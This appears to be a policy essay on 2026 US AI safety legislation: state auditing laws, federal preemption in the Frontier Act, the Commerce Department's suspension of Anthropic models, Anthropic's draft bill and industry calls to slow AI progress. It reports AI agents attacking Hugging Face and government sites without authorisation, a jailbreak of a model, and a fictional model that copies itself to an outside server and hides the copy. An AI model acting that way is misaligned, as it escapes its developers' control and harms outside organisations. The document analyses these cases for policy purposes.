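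In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 directs a state agency to set up a voluntary system for approving independent verification organisations to assess AI models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, a much wider margin than the 48 to 16 for SB 1047.

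Independence is hard to secure even when an auditor has no financial stake in the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free AI services from OpenAI. It also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, but an evaluator that needs so much help from the company it is investigating would struggle to continue if the company withdrew that help. The state agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations.

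### From a moratorium to a bipartisan draft

The first attempt to override state AI laws was a broad ten-year moratorium, which House Republicans added to a tax and spending bill in May 2025. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July. No state had yet enacted a law on frontier models, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on extinction risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

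Trump then acted without Congress. In November 2025 he demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one put indirect pressure on states. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge their AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). New York and Illinois went ahead with AI legislation anyway. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

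On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise, the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft used the same figures as SB 53 for deaths, injuries and damage. According to Tech Times, it also required outside audits twice a year.

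Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would have stopped states from writing these rules but let their attorneys general enforce the federal ones. It would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content, neither of which is mainly about catastrophe.

Many groups rejected the compromise within hours, including unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the compromise would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think that risk justified restricting the states. Some Republicans objected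 too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### The Frontier Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Act (H.R. 9925). It dropped the draft's provisions on subjects such as the workforce and focused on catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

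| Developer | Size test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, but must have trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Reports on new models; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A framework that meets federal minimum requirements; an annual compliance audit; registration; regular reports on internal use |
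| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a federally licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The bill's spending test covers some developers that are exempt from the state laws' heavier duties. A start-up that had earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI would count as large under the bill, but its revenue would be far below the states' threshold. A laboratory with no products to sell would avoid the heavier duties under either system, however much it spent.

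At the highest tier, assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, which a compliance audit does not do. They would also examine risks from the developer's internal use of its models. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. But the bill gives no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, so two competent assessors could disagree widely. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar problem, though it leaves the judgement to the developer rather than an outsider.

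The bill would also close the gap in SB 53's reporting rule by requiring developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

The commerce secretary's emergency power to suspend development would also extend to a model's release and internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model by any other means on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

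A new under secretary for AI security could raise but not lower the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

### What Section 9(b) would override

In return for these duties, Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, so it would apply to existing statutes despite the word "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets.

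States could still enforce general laws, such as those on negligence, and regulate the companies that use AI. They could also protect minors and set rules for their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. Whistleblower protections do not fall under any of the three areas, so California's would probably survive. A duty to be able to shut a model down, as in SB 1047, does not clearly fall under any of them, and a court might have to decide whether a state could impose one.

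The bill is mostly stricter than the state laws it would replace. In California, it would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, increase fines, and set minimum standards for safety frameworks. But Section 9(b) shields every AI developer from the state rules in question, including developers too small to have the federal duties that are supposed to justify the override. For example, a company that trained a model with half of 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill, yet no state could require it to disclose its tests for biological weapons capabilities.

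Section 9(b) has no delayed start, so it would override state requirements to publish frameworks as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish their first frameworks under the federal requirement. Congress could close this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill was better than the June draft. The group still opposed preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, defended the bill's uniform standards in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presenting them as an alternative to different rules in each of the fifty states.

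### The midterm elections and floor preemption

On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised summary of the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revision changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

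If a state required developers to report a loss of control within 24 hours, the July version would have replaced that deadline with the federal 72 hours, while the November version would keep the 24-hour deadline in that state. Floor preemption could also preserve Illinois's audits for a company that the federal bill would not count as large, such as one with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI development in three years. The final wording matters because it is not always obvious which of two rules is more protective. One state might require fuller public disclosure, while another might keep more information secret to stop attackers from using it.

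The elections made a broad ban on state laws much less likely, since Democratic leaders will decide from January which bills reach a vote, but a federal safety law is still not likely. If the Frontier Act doesn't pass before the old Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would require bipartisan compromise even while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. Floor preemption makes that compromise harder in one respect, because it would not create the single national standard that Trump wanted. It might attract Republicans like Roy who object to overriding the states, but they would also have to accept new federal regulation.

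### The cost of separate state laws

Supporters of one national rule argue that companies waste money complying with many different laws. The best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI laws.

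About $561 billion of the total, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, rather than what companies spend on compliance. The calculation assumes that removing state laws would speed up adoption and that faster adoption would make the economy more productive. If the federal government collects about 17% of additional output in tax, the estimate implies more than $3 trillion of extra output. Broadband Breakfast noted that the savings depend on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption raised output by only half as much as expected, the extra tax revenue would also be halved.

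The figure is an even weaker argument against the three frontier safety laws, because it concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. A law on automated hiring might well discourage an employer from adopting AI, but SB 53 gives that employer no duties. It could slow adoption only indirectly, for instance if developers raised prices or delayed models.

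The law firm Skadden called the state laws an emerging patchwork, while another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, saw a common regulatory model. For now the second description fits frontier safety better. A developer could satisfy most of what the three states demand by writing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours and commissioning the audit that Illinois requires. That could change if ten states each licensed their own auditors. A developer might then have to pay for ten examinations of the same model, and its staff would spend time answering the same questions repeatedly when they could have been improving the model's safeguards.

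A national law would have other advantages. The emergency power in the Frontier Act could halt work anywhere in the country, and a federal regulator could hire specialists that each state would struggle to recruit. These are good reasons for Congress to act, but they do not justify removing state laws before it has replaced them. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. People outside California benefit too, since anyone can read a framework that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53.

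State laws need not obstruct a later federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. The main drawback of relying on state laws until Congress acts is that a few large states set the rules for companies whose models people use everywhere, and voters in the other states have no say.

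### Which companies wanted preemption

Most of the large technology companies that took a public position wanted national rules to limit the states. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override pending state laws, and Meta, Google, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz also pressed for national rules. CCIA also fought individual state bills. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

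Supporters of preemption in principle did not always support the proposed bills. Industry groups were among the opponents of the Great American AI Act draft, according to the Washington Examiner. Trahan's office published praise for the Frontier Act from nine organisations, but CCIA was not one of them. A company might accept federal audits in exchange for freedom from stricter state laws, but under floor preemption it would be subject to both.

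Anthropic disagreed with most of the industry. Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, and his November 2026 plan amounts to floor preemption.

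## Who may halt a model: the June 2026 suspension and Anthropic's draft bill

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models. The department used export controls because no AI safety statute gave it that power, and it never publicly explained what danger it had found. Four months later, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would let the government halt a dangerous model, but only with a judge's approval.

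### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To ensure it complied, the company switched off both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

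Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written that Anthropic now needed a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could access either model. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, noted that he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology if an adversary's military could use it for intelligence.

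Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Somebody had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and the company said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It distinguished this from a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and which testers had failed to find in Fable 5 after thousands of hours of trying. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

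This account comes from the company that was losing business, and officials had described their evidence to it only orally. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department overreacted or knew something it did not share. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what the factual basis for the order was, whether rival models had the same abilities, and whether his department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem.

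The suspension order lasted 18 days and ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that the department withdrew the order four days later and that customers regained access on 1 July.

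### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two powers he cited and found both a poor fit. One covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

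Either way, the department could restrict only exports. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Users of Fable 5 send it questions and get answers without seeing the model's parameters or code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

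The department's best reply is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Similarly, an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release. Harvard Law Review called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before it ended.

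Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Export controls are also badly suited to preventing loss of control. The June order restricted foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept running both models inside the company or used them to build successors. A model's escape from a laboratory staffed by US citizens would not have violated the order.

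### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the suspension, Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

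Trump had been due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access to frontier models (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

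Section 3(c) states that nothing in the framework authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick's letter imposed a licensing requirement, but he did not breach the order, because Section 3(c) limits only what the framework authorises and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. However, a developer who read the order on 2 June would have had little reason to expect to need a licence on 12 June. The framework also did not exist yet, since agencies had until 1 August to design it.

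The order has two gaps that matter for existential risk. First, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers might never qualify. Second, if officials discover a serious danger during the 30 days, the order doesn't let them prevent the release, and they would have to find another law, as Lutnick did.

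### How Anthropic's draft bill would work

On 10 June, two days before the suspension, Anthropic published a framework that called on Congress to pass a law letting the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. It then turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the text and reported on it on 16 October. The bill's procedure has five steps, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today.

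1. The developer tests its models, publishes a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tells the Commerce Department about critical incidents.
2. An independent evaluator registered with the department periodically examines the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the fee does not depend on the findings.
3. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
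4. The department, which cannot halt a model by itself, may ask a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to do so.
5. The judge decides whether to suspend the model. The suspension may extend to use inside the company.

The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that these conditions leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud. More surprisingly, they seem to leave out chemical weapons. SB 53, from which Anthropic took the numerical thresholds, would cover a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent, but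 the three categories Politico listed would not.

The timing in the third step is a weakness because the 72 hours start only when the evaluator finishes. An evaluator that saw something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment might not have to tell anyone until the end. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, worried more about who the evaluators would be. The draft requires them to register but not to hold a government licence, and he expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected Bullock's comments and those of other critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

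No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, another provision appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. At the time, eight states were suing OpenAI, seeking to halt its tests of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

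### A grave danger without a date

Heron and Kestrel are two fictional models. In two tests out of 200, Heron copied itself to an outside server and hid the copy. The evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that an escaped copy will disable power grids and cause 100,000 deaths within the next three years. Kestrel has no such tendencies, but criminals have bypassed its safeguards and are using it to attack a hospital network. The evaluator is almost certain that 60 patients will die within the week.

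| Test in the draft bill | Heron | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three kinds of danger | Yes, evading control | Yes, a cyberattack |
| More than 50 deaths | Yes, 100,000 if it happens | Yes, 60 |
| Foreseeable | Yes, the evaluator has foreseen it | Yes |
| Imminent | Doubtful | Yes |
| Expected deaths (probability × number) | 1,000 | About 60 |

A judge could suspend Kestrel. Heron has the higher expected death toll, but the department would struggle to show that any of those deaths were imminent, because nobody knows when or whether an escape would happen. The department could argue that the *risk* is imminent because Heron already has the dangerous tendency, even if the deaths may be years away. Judges might accept this, but the more natural reading is that the catastrophe itself must be imminent, and a company defending its main product would insist on that reading.

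If the bill said "unreasonable" instead of "imminent", as SB 1047 did, the evaluator's estimate would probably be enough to stop Heron. Lowering the bill's threshold from 50 deaths to five would still leave Heron on the market.

The word "imminent" causes the most trouble in cases of loss of control. Once a copy of Heron is on a stranger's server and about to attack a power grid, the danger is clearly imminent, but a judge can then only order the developer to switch off its own machines. By the time the law allows an order, it may be too late for one to help. Misuse is easier to address, because shutting down Kestrel would cut off criminals who depend on the developer's servers.

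The draft would make it hard to act on Amodei's own warnings. In September he had warned that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year, CNA reported. A judge might well doubt that a danger up to a year away was imminent, as the draft requires. The Frontier Act's emergency power also depends on an "imminent" catastrophic risk, but the commerce secretary would interpret the word first.

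The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a real case on which to test Anthropic's draft, alongside the invented ones. The draft requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so Mowshowitz went too far when he argued that the attack would have triggered nothing because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. The threshold for a suspension also concerns what a model may do next, not what it has already done. But to obtain a suspension, the department would have needed evidence that OpenAI's agents were about to do something far worse.

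### Judges or officials

The June suspension is the best argument for involving a judge. Lutnick gave no reasons, published no criteria, and held no hearing before he suspended a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Trump administration had already banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Nobody has shown that the June order was a punishment, but a secretary who doesn't have to give reasons could use such an order to punish a company, and the threat alone might win favours from it. Anthropic got its models back after making commitments that neither side has described publicly.

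An arbitrary power can make AI less safe as well as less free. Developers might learn that good relations with the White House protect them better than good safeguards. They might also share fewer test results if officials could use the results as a pretext for halting a model. Bullock, who otherwise wanted a stronger bill, acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

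Critics objected more to what the department would have to prove than to the judge. According to Calvin, the department would have to explain in detail why no other measure could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to its view. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would hurt the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. In Heron's case, the developer could offer closer monitoring as an alternative, and the department would have to prove that monitoring would fail.

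Mowshowitz wanted the order reversed, so that officials could take a model down at once and the company could challenge them in court soon afterwards. He argued that wrongly suspending a model does less harm than failing to suspend a dangerous one. Three weeks without Fable 5 cost Anthropic money and inconvenienced its customers, but access was restored, whereas an escaped model may be impossible to recall. Anthropic had compared its procedure to the court orders available against dangerous workplaces, and he replied that a judge can grant those temporarily without first notifying the employer.

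His reply also suggests a compromise. Congress could let a judge suspend a model for a few days on the department's evidence alone and require the full proof only at a later hearing. Companies would still be protected from unexplained, indefinite orders. The draft's high standard of proof would do less harm at the hearing because the model would be off while the case was argued.

Calvin and others went further and claimed that the bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought this was arguably true. The claim is right about the states, which would lose a power they now have to go to court. It is less clearly right about the federal government, because the ban on suspensions applies to agencies *other* than Commerce, and Anthropic says the bill would leave export controls in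 place. If so, Lutnick could send the same letter again, and the draft would not protect Anthropic from the treatment that makes the case for a judge so persuasive.

### What Anthropic had said before, and its reply

The role of the judge fits what Anthropic said on the day of the suspension, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also fits the company's reported position on a Senate bill. In July, unnamed sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing the bill. Disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, partly because the company objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar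 (D) were close to*. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The override of state laws is harder to reconcile with the June framework, which held that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said Anthropic's bill failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. His examples were reporting deadlines, internal use and the types of risk. The bill's trigger supports him on the types of risk. The framework named four catastrophic risks, but the three dangers that would let a judge act omit the fourth, AI that speeds up AI development, which is the risk behind recursive self-improvement.

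Bullock, who was kinder than most, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He liked its provisions on continuous auditing and on evaluators' access to information. He still thought it weaker than the Frontier Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no authority to write detailed rules and less power in an emergency. He also thought a bill written after the summer's incidents should have gone further than one introduced in July.

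Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. He said the draft put the June framework into legal language, as policymakers had asked, and did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse of the power to halt a model, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the thresholds came from Californian law and would not free a company from liability for smaller harms, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

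Cimino's firmest promise was that Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. The company was also looking for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended some preemption by saying that certain members of Congress would not vote for a safety law without it. That was a realistic view of Congress at the time, but less realistic for the Congress that voters elected two and a half weeks later.

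Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the planned changes on 20 October. Cimino had not offered to remove the word "imminent". Amodei's proposal of 30 November came closer to removing it. InfoCom reported that the proposal would let the government block training or use once a model's abilities passed set limits without matching safeguards. Such a limit would apply to Heron before anyone could say when it might escape.

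## The 2026 call by AI developers for a slower pace

In 2023, neither Dario Amodei nor Sam Altman signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in the largest AI projects. In September 2026, both said that their industry needed to slow down. They called this "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. President Trump rejected the idea, and the delays since then have been voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit, and OpenAI proposed shared standards for developers.

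### The incidents of summer 2026

During the summer, AI agents from several companies got into outside computer systems without authorisation. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became the best known. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) also mentions attacks on government websites in the United States and Australia. It cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of experiments that had gone wrong, though this number doesn't show how serious most of them were.

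The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but it changed minds in the industry. Until then, researchers had mostly seen models evade controls in contrived laboratory tests. These agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Because the agents were still in testing, MacCarthy and Beier want governments to oversee the development process itself. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of its own models going out of control from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

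Sceptics read the same events differently. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, and noted that "debunkings" of such reports usually blame poor programming or bad security. If that is right, developers mainly need better-isolated tests. But building those tests would still take time, and a company in a close race has a reason not to take that time. The article also accepted that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

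### Self-improvement and the employees' letter

AI's growing role in building AI was the other reason for the change of mind. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since more code doesn't necessarily improve anything. In November, METR, a non-profit evaluator, used a more direct measure and found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time.

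Anthropic's June paper also suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. Scientific American noted that the paper gave few specifics. The paper did cite agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model, and it said that the leading laboratories would all have to take part.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes an explanation of the title by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to keeping the brakes working and not fitting a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Eth thought almost everyone who signed still wanted better chatbots, medicine and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. Another commentator sympathised but had no idea how anyone would measure the pace.

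### Amodei's September essay and the replies

By early September, several people had left Anthropic with public warnings. They included Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, a safety researcher who said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

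His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown a level of misalignment that could be catastrophic in more capable agents. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, because Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

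Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone much. Studying them to learn about alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he wanted companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment, test more thoroughly, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

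Under his plan, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. Of these four, only Altman made a specific promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no need for common limits.

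Trump rejected the call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied indirectly that a slowdown could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. Beijing was also hostile to the call.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, which probably helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

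### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went beyond voluntary steps and outlined five elements that a federal law should contain. UA.News gives the fullest account of them.

1. Risk assessment: companies would assess a model's dangers before each training run and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would also have to make serious incidents public.
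2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. A regulator could block a model that was too dangerous.
3. Embedded evaluators: the law would require every frontier developer to admit them. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: for 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for work on safety and compliance.
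5. Pacing the frontier: the law could cap the computing power that companies devote to greater capability. Alternatively, it could forbid them to train or deploy models beyond a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the latter and would let an agency set the levels.

The waiting period would apply even to a model with no known fault. Suppose a developer finishes a much better model on 1 March and the wait is 90 days. If the model passes its tests, the developer can sell it the next day and use it to search for security flaws, but cannot use it to help design a successor until 30 May. People would use the interval to study the new model. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He wrote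 that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported the principles but doubted that the first three would have much effect. A company can write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He pointed out that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy. He also observed that only weeks after promising evaluators the same access as employees, developers had not given them all of it, partly to protect intellectual property.

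According to Common Dreams (2026), Charlie Bullock thought the essay was very good but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was its own much weaker draft from October. Amodei wrote that one of his top priorities would be to get as much of the five-part plan as possible passed. Anthropic's support for a particular bill would be better evidence than either essay.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

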